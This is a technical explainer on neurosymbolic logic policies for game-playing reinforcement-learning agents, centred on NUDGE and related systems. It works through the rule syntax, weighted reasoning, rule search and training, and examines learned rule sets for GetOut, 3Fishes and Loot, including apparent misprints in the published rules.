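# Rewriting the rules of neurosymbolic logic policies in game-playing agents

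## What a logic policy is and why someone would edit one

A logic policy is a set of if-then rules by which a game-playing program chooses its next move. One such rule, in plain English, is "jump if an enemy is close to the agent". A person who reads the policy can find that line, delete it, change its condition or write another one next to it. The line comes from NUDGE, a learning system that Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*. In logic notation it looks like this:

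```
0.574: jump(X) :- closeby(O1,O2), type(O1,agent), type(O2,enemy).
```

Leaving aside the number, the rule means that the agent should jump if some object O1 is close to some object O2, O1 is the agent and O2 is an enemy. The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". The head, to the left of the sign, names the action, and the body, to the right, lists the conditions. `jump`, `closeby` and `type` are predicates, which are names for properties or relations that can hold of objects. `O1` and `O2` are variables and can stand for any object on the screen, while `agent` and `enemy` are constants and always mean the same thing. An atom is a predicate applied to particular terms, such as `closeby(O1,O2)`.

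Logicians call a rule of this kind a definite clause. The general form $A \,\text{:-}\, B_1, \ldots, B_n$ is shorthand for $A \lor \neg B_1 \lor \ldots \lor \neg B_n$, which is false only when every condition holds and the head does not.

The X in the head has no effect in this example, because the game has only one figure to control and one jump button. Other rule languages do use this variable. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the rule `pickup(X) :- key(X), door(Y), samecolor(X,Y)`, where X is the key the agent should pick up, which must be the same colour as the door. That paper's rules only steer a neural learner towards promising moves while it explores, whereas in NUDGE the rules are the whole policy.

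The systems discussed here give each atom a valuation, a number from 0 to 1 for how true it is in the current state, whereas textbook logic allows only true or false. Delfosse and colleagues use the example of a frame in which "object 1 is the agent" has the valuation 0.8, "object 2 is an enemy" has 0.6 and "the two are close" has 0.3. The code or formula that computes this number is the predicate's valuation function; the one for `closeby` uses the positions of the two objects. The 0.574 at the front of the rule is a rule weight, not a valuation. It scales how much the rule contributes to its action and does not mean that jumping is right 57 per cent of the time. Training raises or lowers the weight according to the reward that follows.

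Those weights come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error without being shown the correct move. At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, and the game moves to the next state. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. NUDGE's experiments set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its value. Because the agent learns only from the return, training reinforces any behaviour that raises it, including behaviour the task's designers did not intend.

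Most game-playing agents keep their policy in a neural network that takes in pixels. A common way to train one is proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits each policy update to a small step, and neural PPO agents are the usual comparison for logic policies. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a general definition of a logic policy as a set of logical rules that map features of the environment to actions, with the task designer defining the predicates for both. A person therefore usually fixes the vocabulary before learning starts. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that this limits NUDGE, which can approximate a neural policy only if its predicates and objects are expressive enough.

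### Objects instead of pixels

Rules in a logic policy refer to objects such as enemies, but a game frame is only a grid of coloured pixels. The frame must first be converted into an object-centric state, which is a list of objects with properties such as type and position. *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) represents this state as a table with one row per object and one column per property. For the submarine game Seaquest, the rows include the player's submarine, the sharks, the divers and the oxygen bar, and the columns include coordinates, orientation and a value. The table holds a zero where a property doesn't apply to an object, such as the orientation of the oxygen bar.

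An object detector, usually a neural network, can produce this list from the image. Research on Atari games mostly uses a method that takes less computation, which is to read the objects from the game's memory. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents a library that does this. An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of memory, and in some games one byte combines an object's category with its orientation and an offset. To decode the bytes, the researchers had people and trained agents play while a colour-based vision method tracked the objects on screen, then looked for correlations between the tracked positions and each byte. They also changed bytes by hand and watched what moved. The library runs about 50 times faster than the colour-based method.

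The memory reader is also accurate, at least by the measure available. On seven games it reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed and spurious detections) of 93.9, against 77.3 and 31.5 for two learned object detectors. Delfosse and colleagues scored the memory reader against their own vision method, so the 93.9 measures agreement between two of their tools. The object list leaves out walls and mazes because they count only small things that the player can interact with. This hardly matters in Pong, but the maze is most of the problem in MsPacman, and a rule cannot mention the wall that blocks the way.

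Nearly all the results on Atari logic policies therefore assume almost perfect object detection. When Shindo and colleagues randomly removed objects from the list after training, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, their agents' scores fell markedly. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added milder noise during training, with 5 per cent of objects missed and position errors of about 3 pixels. Their object-based neural agents learned about as well as they did without the noise in every game tested except Kangaroo. The two tests differ in both the amount of noise and its timing, so they don't show how much training with bad detections would help a logic policy.

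### Why anyone would want to edit a policy

A shortcut is a strategy that earns reward in training by relying on something other than what the task is about, as when an agent plays Pong by following the enemy's paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found this while inspecting their SCoBots agents, which choose actions from readable concepts such as the distance between two objects. On an overview page, their group at TU Darmstadt says more broadly that "Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts". Their evidence comes from Atari games, and the claim may not hold as broadly elsewhere. But even one shortcut is reason enough to want to correct an agent that otherwise plays well.

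It is hard to know where to begin editing a neural policy. The neural PPO agent that Shindo and colleagues use for comparison has three convolutional layers and one large linear layer, or about 1.7 million weights before the output, going by the sizes in their appendix. No single weight represents the enemy paddle. Every decision runs through the same layers, so a change that fixes one situation will disturb others in ways nobody can predict. The remaining option is to change the training (a new reward, new data, or a game with the misleading object hidden) and retrain in the hope that the agent learns something better.

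The logic half of the Seaquest agent in *BlendRL* has six action rules. One of them sends the submarine up when oxygen is low, so someone who wanted to remove that behaviour would know which rule to delete. Delfosse and colleagues adapted a NUDGE agent to a changed game by replacing one atom with another, and they remark that a neural agent can't be edited this way. A rule list therefore seems to show where to make a correction. But several rules can lead to the same action, so experiments are needed to check whether deleting one removes the behaviour.

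### The games

Researchers in this area often use the same few games. Atari games test reflexes more than reasoning, so Delfosse and colleagues built three games for NUDGE by modifying ones from the Procgen benchmark. All three give the agent a list of objects directly. They also have game variants, which change a feature to test what the agent relies on.

GetOut is a platform game in which the agent has to fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding a moving enemy. The variant GetOut+ has a larger world and five enemies, two of which don't move. In 3Fishes, the agent controls a fish that has to eat a smaller fish and avoid a bigger one. In 3Fishes-C, all the fish are the same size, and the agent has to eat the green fish and avoid the red one. In Loot, the agent has to collect keys to open one or two locked chests, each with a key of its own colour. Loot-C has the same task but changes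 the colours of the chests.

The other three are Atari games. In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down and tries to return a ball past its opponent, a simple program that follows the ball's height with a small delay. In Seaquest, the agent's submarine collects divers, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Surfacing with no diver on board reduces the agent's reward, which makes refilling oxygen hard to learn.

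In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her captive joey at the top, past monkeys she can punch and coconuts she has to dodge. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than the rescue, so agents tend to stay there and punch. Delfosse and colleagues attribute this to an ill-defined reward. This differs from the shortcut in Pong, where the agent does what the score rewards but relies on the wrong cue. The difference matters to anyone editing the policy, because in Kangaroo the score itself favors the unwanted behavior, and any further training on it will pull the agent back towards the monkeys.

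### From block stacking to Atari

Relational reinforcement learning, which Džeroski and colleagues proposed in 2001, was the first method to combine logic with reinforcement learning. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) reports that it learned first-order rules for stacking blocks without knowing beforehand how the blocks would behave, and that the rules carried over well to similar tasks. However, it scaled badly, and because its symbolic operations had no gradients, it could not use the training methods that were making neural networks successful.

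Inductive logic programming, the task of finding rules that fit a set of positive and negative examples, offered a way around the second obstacle. Evans and Grefenstette made this task differentiable in 2018. Their system, ∂ILP, generates many candidate rules from templates in advance and assigns a trainable weight to each combination of them. It deduces conclusions with soft truth values, then adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the conclusions match the labels. At that stage, the approach still required labelled examples.

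Jiang and Luo trained their system, Neural Logic RL, with reward instead of correct answers. It learned to stack and unstack four blocks and to walk along a cliff. In the block tasks, it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.02 for each step before that. Jiang and Luo gave it as few predicates as possible, and it had to invent the auxiliary ones itself. Invented predicates let a system express more, but the reader isn't told what they mean. The number of candidate rules also grows exponentially with the number of actions, objects and relations, which limited the method to small abstract worlds.

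NUDGE addresses both problems by using a neural agent that already plays well. It keeps candidate rules that select the same actions as that agent, so it needs far fewer of them, and it builds them from predicates that people have named. BlendRL, which appeared in 2024 and was published at the ICLR conference in 2025, replaces the rule search with GPT-4o, a large language model that writes the predicates, their valuation functions and the action rules from a description of the game. Training then sets the weights, and a neural policy shares control with the rules.

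Two 2026 papers continue this work. *Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* uses the same kind of differentiable reasoning to pretrain deep agents, and *GRAIL* addresses concept grounding, which is how a predicate is tied to what happens on the screen. NUDGE, BlendRL, SCoBots and OCAtari all have authors at TU Darmstadt, and Quentin Delfosse and Kristian Kersting are on all four papers. The people who built the agents also built the tool that supplies the objects and ran most of the tests, so independent replications would be valuable.

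What a person can do with such a policy depends on how readable the learned rules are once they have weights and several compete for the same action, and on what limits the person's ability to correct the agent by rewriting them. If a neural network shares control, it can act regardless of what the rules recommend. A predicate may compute something other than what its name suggests, and one that the learner invented may have no meaning that anyone can state.

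## How weighted rules choose an action and how they are learned

NUDGE converts the list of objects on screen into valuations, applies its weighted rules to them, and converts the results into a probability for each move. Delfosse and colleagues write this as a chain of three functions:

$$\pi(s_t) = f^{act}\big(f^{reason}(f^{perceive}(s_t))\big)$$

The middle function contains all the rules and their weights. It consists of products, sums, exponentials and logarithms, so a reader can redo the calculation by hand for a single frame and see why one rule prevailed over another.

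### From objects to valuations

A ground atom is an atom with particular objects in place of its variables, such as `closeby(obj1,obj2)`. NUDGE lists every ground atom that its vocabulary allows and stores their valuations in one vector. It computes the valuation of each atom about the state with the predicate's valuation function. The function for `closeby`, for example, uses the distance between the two objects. Atoms about actions, such as `jump(agent)`, start at 0 because no rule has supported them yet.

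*Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) describes the same conversion for an earlier reasoner, in which a designer can also state facts directly as background knowledge. These facts get a valuation of 1.0.

### From valuations to a score for each action

The jump rule has two variables, O1 and O2, and NUDGE tries every way of filling them with objects. GetOut has an agent, a key, a door and an enemy, which makes twelve ordered pairs. For each match $k$ of rule $i$, NUDGE multiplies the valuations of the atoms in the body:

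$$b_{i,k} = \prod_{l} v[\text{atom } l \text{ of rule } i \text{ under match } k]$$

The product acts as a logical "and". If one atom has a valuation of 0, so does the whole body, and eleven of the twelve pairs get a valuation of 0 because their objects are of the wrong type. Uncertainty also accumulates across atoms. In the frame described earlier, the three atoms of the jump rule have valuations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, so the body's valuation is only 0.144. Five atoms at 0.9 each give 0.59, so long rules are weaker than short ones even when all their conditions nearly hold.

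NUDGE then combines the matches of a rule with a soft-or, a smooth version of the maximum:

$$c_i = \gamma \log \sum_{k} \exp(b_{i,k}/\gamma)$$

With a smoothing parameter $\gamma > 0$, the soft-or of $S$ matches lies between the largest $b_{i,k}$ and that value plus $\gamma \log S$. At $\gamma = 0.01$, twelve matches can add at most 0.025. At $\gamma = 1$, twelve matches with a body of 0 would give about 2.5, which is too large for a degree of truth, so $\gamma$ must be small, though the paper gives no value. A plain maximum would choose almost the same actions, but it would pass a training signal only to the best match, while the soft-or passes some to every match.

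The rule weights come in next. Suppose there are $C$ candidate rules and the designer wants a policy of about $M$ rules. NUDGE creates $M$ weight vectors, each with one raw number per candidate, and applies a softmax to each vector:

$$w^*_{m,i} = \frac{\exp(w_{m,i})}{\sum_{i'} \exp(w_{m,i'})}$$

After the softmax, the numbers in each vector are positive and sum to 1. Delfosse and colleagues interpret $w^*_{m,i}$ as the probability that candidate $i$ is the $m$-th rule of the policy. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023), which trains weighted rules to classify images, gives an example with three candidates and two vectors, [0.1, 0.7, 0.2] and [0.8, 0.1, 0.1]. The first vector mostly selects candidate 2, the second mostly selects candidate 1, and candidate 3 has little influence. A single vector would tend to settle on one rule, so a policy with several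 rules needs several vectors.

For each action atom $j$, NUDGE computes a weighted sum for every vector and combines the sums with another soft-or:

$$h_{j,m} = \sum_{i} w^*_{m,i}\, c_{i,j}, \qquad r_j = \gamma \log \sum_{m} \exp(h_{j,m}/\gamma)$$

Here $c_{i,j}$ equals $c_i$ if rule $i$ has atom $j$ as its head, and 0 otherwise. The 0.574 in front of the jump rule is one of these $w^*$ values, and it caps what the rule can contribute through that vector, even when an enemy is right next to the agent.

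NUDGE can repeat the calculation for several rounds, feeding the results of each into the next, so that the conclusion of one rule can serve as a condition of another. Its learned action rules have only state atoms in their bodies, so one round is enough to derive every action. More rounds are useful when a rule set contains intermediate predicates.

GetOut has only one control for moving right, but the agent may have different reasons to use it. NUDGE therefore allows several action predicates for one game action, such as one for going right to the key and another for going right to the door. In the formal definition these are simply $right^{(1)}$ and $right^{(2)}$, and Delfosse and colleagues added the descriptive names to help readers. A further soft-or combines all the predicates that belong to game action $a$ into one score, $val(a)$. A softmax over these scores gives the probability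 of each action:

$$p(a) = \frac{\exp(val(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(val(a'))}$$

*Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* still uses these reasoning equations almost unchanged, but its rules choose between pretrained skills, such as climbing up, instead of single moves. The system drops the reasoner after pretraining because running it at every step slows the agent down.

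### One pass with numbers

Suppose that in a frame of GetOut the agent has no key, the key is to its right and an enemy is near. Two of the learned rules apply. The jump rule has a weight of 0.574, and the rule that sends the agent right if it has no key and the key is on that side has a weight of 0.291.

Let `closeby` be 0.9 for the agent and the enemy, and let every other atom in the two bodies be 1. The body of the jump rule is then 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9, and its contribution is 0.574 × 0.9, or about 0.517. The body of the other rule is fully satisfied, but its contribution is only 0.291 × 1 = 0.291. Jumping therefore gets the higher score although its conditions hold less completely. The two rules would tie at a `closeby` of 0.291/0.574, or about 0.51. Below that, going for the key gets the higher score. (The calculation assumes a small $\gamma$ and ignores any weight that other vectors place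 on the same two rules.)

No rule supports going left or standing idle in this frame, so both score 0. The softmax turns the four scores into about 33 per cent for jumping, 27 per cent for going right and 20 per cent each for the other two. This distribution is surprisingly flat for an agent with an enemy next to it. When all scores lie between 0 and 1, the last formula cannot make any action more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as another. Yet the overview figure in the NUDGE paper shows 0.85 for going right and 0.01 for standing idle in the same frame. Either the figure is only schematic, or the program scales the scores up before the softmax. Scaling would not change the order of the actions, but it would change how often the agent takes an action that no rule supports.

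### What the weights add

Delfosse and colleagues tested how much the weights matter by keeping the rules and fixing every weight at 1.0. In the frame above, this would reverse the decision, because going right would score 1 and jumping 0.9. The agents with fixed weights, which the paper calls "classic", still used graded predicates such as `closeby`. The table gives average returns with standard deviations.

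| Game | NUDGE | Same rules, all weights 1.0 | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut | 17.86 ± 2.86 | 11.59 ± 4.29 | −22.5 ± 0.41 |
| 3Fishes | 0.05 ± 0.27 | −0.24 ± 0.29 | −0.73 ± 0.05 |
| Loot | 5.66 ± 0.59 | 0.51 ± 0.74 | 0.57 ± 0.39 |

The weights clearly matter in Loot, where the same rules without them did no better than random play. In the other two games, the trained weights also did better on average, but the ranges overlap, so the paper's claim of "clearly outperforms" for all three games is too strong. Still, the Loot result shows that someone who reads the rules without their weights can be badly wrong about what the agent will do.

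Other designs settle conflicts between rules without such weights. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEXUS, in which rules choose between neural skills. In the purely symbolic version, no two rules may apply in the same state, so every choice of skill can be traced to exactly one rule. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that conditions that never overlap become hard to write when several skills make sense at once. For example, a submarine may need to shoot a nearby enemy or surface for oxygen, and the better choice depends on how close the enemy is and how much oxygen remains. Another version of NEXUS therefore allows the conditions to overlap and uses a learned value function to choose among the skills whose conditions are met.

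NUDGE handles the same conflict with one fixed weight per rule, so the balance between two rules can shift from state to state only as far as the valuations in their bodies shift. This makes the decision easy to recompute, but the decision depends heavily on how finely the predicates measure danger or urgency.

### Searching for candidate rules

The forward pass needs a set of candidate rules. People can write them, or NUDGE can search for rules that agree with a neural agent that already plays well. The reasoner works the same way in both cases.

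The search begins with a short starter rule for each action predicate, which the researchers supply. For jumping, it is:

```
jump(X) :- type(O1,agent), type(O2,enemy).
```

A person has therefore connected jumping with enemies before the search begins. The search adds only `closeby(O1,O2)` to this rule, which is a real discovery but a smaller one than it appears from the finished rule.

NUDGE finds candidate rules by beam search. In each round, it extends every current rule by one atom in every allowed way, scores the results, and keeps the best few to extend in the next round. The rules kept in each round go into the candidate set, so the set can contain both a general rule and a more specific version of it. The learned weights then determine how much each one counts.

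*Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Structured Examples* (2021) had already used this kind of search, and it also assigned several weights to each rule so that a program could contain more than one. It scored a candidate by the number of positive examples that followed from it. A game provides no such labelled examples. NUDGE uses the neural agent's action probabilities in a set of recorded states $\mathcal{X}$ in their place:

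$$eval(R) = \frac{1}{N(R,\mathcal{X})} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{X}} \pi_\theta(s)^\top \pi_{R}(s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the neural agent's distribution over actions in state $s$, and $\pi_R(s)$ is the distribution of a logic policy whose only rule is $R$, with weight 1. The dot product multiplies the two probabilities for each action and adds the results, so it is large when both policies favour the same action.

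The normalisation term $N$ adds up how strongly the body of the rule holds over all recorded states and all matches $\tau$:

$$N(R,\mathcal{X}) = \sum_{\tau} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{X}} \prod_{j} v_s[j]$$

The product runs over the atoms in the body under match $\tau$. Without the division by $N$, rules with few conditions would get high scores just because they apply often. Suppose there are 100 recorded states with an enemy close by in 10 of them, and the neural agent jumps with probability 0.9 in those 10 and 0.05 in the rest. For simplicity, let a rule's score before division be the sum of the neural agent's jump probabilities over the states where the rule applies. The starter rule applies in all 100 states and scores 10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.05 = 13.5, while the rule with `closeby` applies in 10 states and scores only 9. Dividing by $N$ gives 0.135 for the starter rule and 0.9 for the rule with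 `closeby`, which correctly ranks the `closeby` rule higher.

As printed, the formula can also overcorrect, giving an enormous score to a rule that hardly ever applies. When its only rule does not apply, $\pi_R$ spreads its probability evenly over the actions, so with four actions the dot product is always 0.25. The total for a rule that hardly ever applies therefore grows by 0.25 in nearly every state, and the formula then divides that total by a number close to 0. The formula has no safeguard against this, so a working program probably needs one.

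The search also depends on which actions the neural agent took. Delfosse and colleagues note that if the recorded history contains no instance of an action, all rules for that action get the same score and the search becomes random. For example, if the agent spent every recorded game of Kangaroo punching monkeys on the bottom floor, the search would have no examples from which to learn when to climb. Because the score measures agreement with the neural agent, not success at the task, a rule that reproduces one of the agent's shortcuts can score as well as a sound rule if the available predicates can express it.

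### What a rule is allowed to mention

The search can add only atoms that a person has permitted in advance. The permissions are called mode declarations, a device from inductive logic programming. Two of those for GetOut are:

```
modeb(2, type(-object,+type))
modeb(1, closeby(+object,+object))
```

The `b` in `modeb` stands for the body of a rule. The number limits how often the predicate may occur, and the words in brackets give the kind of term that belongs in each place. A plus marks an input variable, a minus marks an output variable, and `#` marks a constant. For example, the declarations for Loot include `color(+object,#color)`, so a rule in that game may name a specific colour.

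GetOut has four more declarations, for `on_left`, `on_right`, `have_key` and `not_have_key`, and each predicate may occur once. None of the declarations describes speed or direction of movement, so no learned rule can distinguish an approaching enemy from one moving away. The neural agent for the same game does receive velocities, and the enemy's vertical velocity was among its most important inputs in one frame that Delfosse and colleagues analysed. If the agent's skill depends on velocities, the rules can reproduce only the part that positions and keys explain.

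Short lists also keep the search manageable. The starter rule for jumping uses both permitted `type` atoms, which leaves five other predicates. Each can be absent or appear in one of two forms. A two-place predicate can take O1 and O2 in either order, and a one-place predicate can take either O1 or O2. This gives $3^5 = 243$ possible bodies for the starter rule. The declarations for 3Fishes leave eight two-place relations besides `type`, so the same count gives $3^8 = 6561$. Each additional relation triples the number, and a third object variable would make it grow much faster.

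The published declarations are slightly incomplete. The printed rules for 3Fishes use a predicate `is_smaller_than`, but the list for that game contains only `bigger_than`. Anyone repeating the search would have to check the code for the declarations it actually used.

People thus decide which relations a rule may contain and, through the valuation functions, what each relation computes. *GRAIL* identifies this dependence on hand-specified predicates as a limitation of both NUDGE and BlendRL, and tries to learn the valuation functions from play. However, a well-chosen set of predicates can rule out some shortcuts before training starts, because an agent cannot learn a rule about an object or relation that its vocabulary leaves out.

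### Training the weights

Once it has its candidates, NUDGE gives them random weights and improves these by playing. It uses an actor-critic method, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates how well things are going. The actor here is the logic policy. The critic is a neural network $v_\phi$ that estimates the return the agent can expect from a state. After each step, NUDGE computes

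$$\delta = r_t + \gamma\, v_\phi(s_{t+1}) - v_\phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor for later rewards and has nothing to do with the smoothing parameter of the soft-or. A positive $\delta$ means that the step turned out better than the critic had predicted. NUDGE then changes the weights by

$$\mathbf{W} \leftarrow \mathbf{W} + \delta\, \nabla_{\mathbf{W}} \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

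This makes the chosen action more likely in similar states if the result was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse. The critic learns from the same $\delta$. The policy doesn't use the critic to choose actions, so a person editing the finished policy can ignore it.

The softmax makes the candidates in a vector compete with each other. Differentiating the weighted sum from the forward pass gives

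$$\frac{\partial h_{j,m}}{\partial w_{m,i}} = w^*_{m,i}\,(c_{i,j} - h_{j,m})$$

When training raises the score of action $j$, a rule's weight therefore rises only if the rule supports that action more strongly than the vector's weighted average. In the GetOut frame, the jump rule has a share of 0.574, its body is at 0.9 and the weighted sum is 0.517. If a jump turns out well, the push on the rule's raw weight is proportional to 0.574 × (0.9 − 0.517), or about 0.22. For a rule in the same vector that has a share of 0.2 and supports a different action, the push is proportional to 0.2 × (0 − 0.517), or about −0.10, so repeated success concentrates the vector on one rule. These figures omit the full gradient's terms for the other actions.

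Delfosse and colleagues trained five weight vectors over ten candidate rules in GetOut. The weights were spread out before training and sharply peaked afterwards, with low weights on the redundant rules. NUDGE can then remove rules with low weights to make the policy easier to read. The peaks varied in height. The vector that selected the rule for going right to the key gave it a weight of only 0.291, leaving 71 per cent on other candidates, while one rule in Loot reached 0.995.

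The equations above are for the plain actor-critic method, but training used PPO. The agent also took random actions with a probability that fell from 1 to a minimum of 0.02 during training.

Weights can also be learned from an expert's actions instead of from reward. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) uses the same kind of reasoner with a predefined set of rules and trains the weights to maximize the probability of the expert's recorded actions. A high weight then means that the rule helps predict what the expert did, whereas in NUDGE it means that relying on the rule was associated with higher returns, which can also be true of a shortcut.

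### The results from 2023

Delfosse and colleagues compared NUDGE with a neural PPO agent on GetOut, 3Fishes and Loot. Both received lists of objects, so the neural agent did not also have to learn to recognise objects. The results appear only as learning curves. They report that NUDGE reached higher returns in 3Fishes, varied less between runs in GetOut and converged faster in Loot. Both agents trained for 800,000 steps, except in Loot, where the neural agent needed 5 million. The speed comparison somewhat favours NUDGE, because its search relies on a neural agent that must be trained first. On a harder version of Loot, where the agent must also reach an exit after opening everything, the curves again show NUDGE doing better.

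A second comparison tested the guided search by removing it. The unguided agents kept every rule that the refinement step generated, without using a neural agent to select among them, and then trained the weights by the same actor-critic method. They had 5 rules in GetOut, 30 in 3Fishes and 40 in Loot, while the smallest version of NUDGE had 5, 6 and 8. The unguided agents did worse than both NUDGE and neural PPO in all three games. In GetOut the number of rules was equal, so the gap with NUDGE there must come from which rules the agents had. The unguided agent is labelled "Neural Logic RL" in the plots, but it is a reconstruction that uses NUDGE's training method, so the result does not directly measure Jiang and Luo's original system.

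Delfosse and colleagues also report scores for two Atari games. NUDGE scored 6259 ± 1150 in Asterix, where the player collects some objects and avoids others, and 21.4 ± 0.8 in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road. They compared it with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural agent that estimates the return of each action and prefers the highest. The DQN scores, which they took from an earlier paper, were 124.5 in Asterix and 25.8 in Freeway. The DQN's Asterix score is hard to believe, because random play scored 235 and a trained DQN should not do worse than that. The score may be an error or come from a different scale, so it is poor evidence that NUDGE beats neural agents at Asterix. In Freeway, NUDGE scored about 17 per cent lower than the DQN, which Delfosse and colleagues describe as similar.

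Human experts wrote the rules for both Atari games, and NUDGE learned only the weights. For GetOut, 3Fishes and Loot, the search built the rules from the researchers' starter rules and permitted predicates, and the learning curves also include a version with expert rules. The score tables for these three games label the agent only "NUDGE", without specifying the version. The evidence that NUDGE can find good rules therefore comes from a few small games that its developers adapted, while the Atari scores show that it can weight rules written by people. Rules written by people and rules found by the search have the same form, so a reader cannot tell from a rule alone which kind it is.

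## Reading a learned rule set

Delfosse and colleagues print the policies that NUDGE learned for GetOut, 3Fishes and Loot. For readers, they gave most of the rule heads names such as `right_go_to_door`. These names seem to give both the action and the reason for it, but they don't affect what the agent does. Anyone who wants to correct the agent should therefore check each name against the body of its rule before relying on it.

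### Checking the names against the conditions

The check depends on the order of the arguments. In the paper, `on_right(O2,O1)` means that the key (O2) is to the right of the agent (O1). Presumably `on_left`, `on_top` and `is_bigger_than` also describe the first object relative to the second.

All five GetOut rules pass. For example, `right_go_to_door`, which has a weight of 0.562, requires the agent to have the key and to be on the left of the door, so it should go right. The other walking rules are just as sensible, although they express direction in two ways. `left_go_to_door` requires the door to be on the left of the agent, while `left_go_get_key` requires the agent to be on the right of the key. The two forms are equivalent only if the valuation functions for `on_left` and `on_right` mirror each other. Three of the four walking rules use `on_left`, so adjusting that function would not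 affect the fourth.

The eight Loot rules also pass. Four send the agent up, down, left or right towards a key, and four send it towards a door, which must be the chest in the game description. The door rules contain `have_key(O2)`, where O2 is the door. This presumably means that the agent holds the key that fits the door, although read literally it means that the door has a key. In GetOut, the same predicate takes the agent as its argument, so copying the condition from one game to the other would change its meaning.

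None of the Loot rules refers to colour, although the search could have included it. A reader could predict from this that new chest colours would not affect the agent's performance, as long as `have_key` still matches keys to chests correctly. The prediction holds in Loot-C, where the unmodified agent scored 5.63 ± 0.33, compared with 5.66 ± 0.59 in the original game.

The rules for 3Fishes are much harder to reconcile with their names. The agent should eat the smaller fish and avoid the bigger one. The table lists the conditions of five rules in words.

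| Name | Weight | What the body requires |
|---|---|---|
| `right_to_eat` | 0.779 | The agent is bigger than the fish, and the fish is to its left |
| `up_to_dodge` | 0.699 | The fish is close, bigger than the agent and lower down |
| `up_to_eat` | 0.601 | The fish is bigger than the agent and to its left |
| `left_to_eat` | 0.581 | The fish is close and to the agent's left |
| `down_to_dodge` | 0.445 | The fish is bigger than the agent and to its left |

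Only the two dodging rules clearly do what their names suggest. `up_to_eat` has the same body as `down_to_dodge` and applies when the other fish is too big to eat. The rule makes sense, since moving up is as good a way to avoid a big fish on the left as moving down, but its name is wrong. Someone who wanted the agent to chase less food might delete `up_to_eat` and instead remove one of the agent's ways of escaping.

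`left_to_eat` never tests size, so it sends the agent towards any nearby fish on its left, including the one that can eat it. `right_to_eat` does test size, but as printed it sends the agent right when the food is on the left.

Some of this may come from misprints. If `right_to_eat` should contain `on_left(O1,O2)` instead of `on_left(O2,O1)`, the fish is on the right and the rule makes sense. The undeclared predicate `is_smaller_than` in the same list also suggests that someone edited the list by hand.

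A different argument convention does not solve the problem. If `is_bigger_than(O2,O1)` meant that O1 is bigger than O2, `up_to_eat` would apply to edible fish, as its name suggests, but `right_to_eat` would apply to fish that are too big to eat, and `down_to_dodge` would make the agent dodge its food. Reversing both `on_left` and `on_right` would fix `right_to_eat` but break `left_to_eat`. At least one line must have a mistake in its name or body.

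The scores do not show which it is, because NUDGE's average of close to zero in 3Fishes could come from an agent that mostly dodges or from one that eats and is sometimes eaten. Anyone with the code could find out by placing a small fish to the left of the agent in a single frame and seeing which way the agent moves.

### What the weights decide

Even when every name is right, a reader needs the rules' weights to predict much of the agent's behaviour. In GetOut, the jump rule competes with whichever walking rule applies. In the previous section's example, it outweighed the rule for going right to the key once `closeby` exceeded about 0.51. Dividing the other walking rules' weights by the jump rule's weight, 0.574, gives the remaining thresholds.

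| What the agent would otherwise do | Weight | Jumping wins if `closeby` exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Go right to the key | 0.291 | 0.51 |
| Go left to the door | 0.296 | 0.52 |
| Go left to the key | 0.315 | 0.55 |
| Go right to the door | 0.562 | 0.98 |

In three of the four cases, the agent jumps once `closeby`, the degree to which the enemy counts as close, is slightly above 0.5. When the agent is heading to a door on the right, it keeps walking until `closeby` is almost 1. Someone who had read only the wording of the rules would expect it to be equally careful in all four cases.

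Like the earlier example, these thresholds assume a small smoothing parameter and a valuation of 1 for every atom other than `closeby`. They also assume that the agent takes the highest-scoring action. If it samples from the plain softmax instead, there is no sharp threshold, because two actions with nearly equal scores are nearly equally likely.

The calculation also assumes that only the printed weights matter. The weight vector for the jump rule puts 0.426 of its weight on other candidate rules, and the printed policy does not show which ones. Suppose 0.2 of that were on the short starter rule for jumping, which requires only that an agent and an enemy exist. That rule would apply in every frame, so jumping would score 0.574 × `closeby` + 0.2 and would beat going right to the door once `closeby` reached 0.63 instead of 0.98. A reader therefore needs the full weight vectors to predict close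 decisions.

The effect of the thresholds on play depends on the valuation function for `closeby`, which Delfosse and colleagues describe as a binary classification based on distance. If its value rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 within a few pixels, 0.51 and 0.98 correspond to almost the same distance, and the agent jumps at about the same moment on every walk. If the value rises gradually, the agent lets the enemy come much closer before jumping when it is heading for a door on the right. Judging how cautious the agent is therefore requires knowing both the weight and the valuation function.

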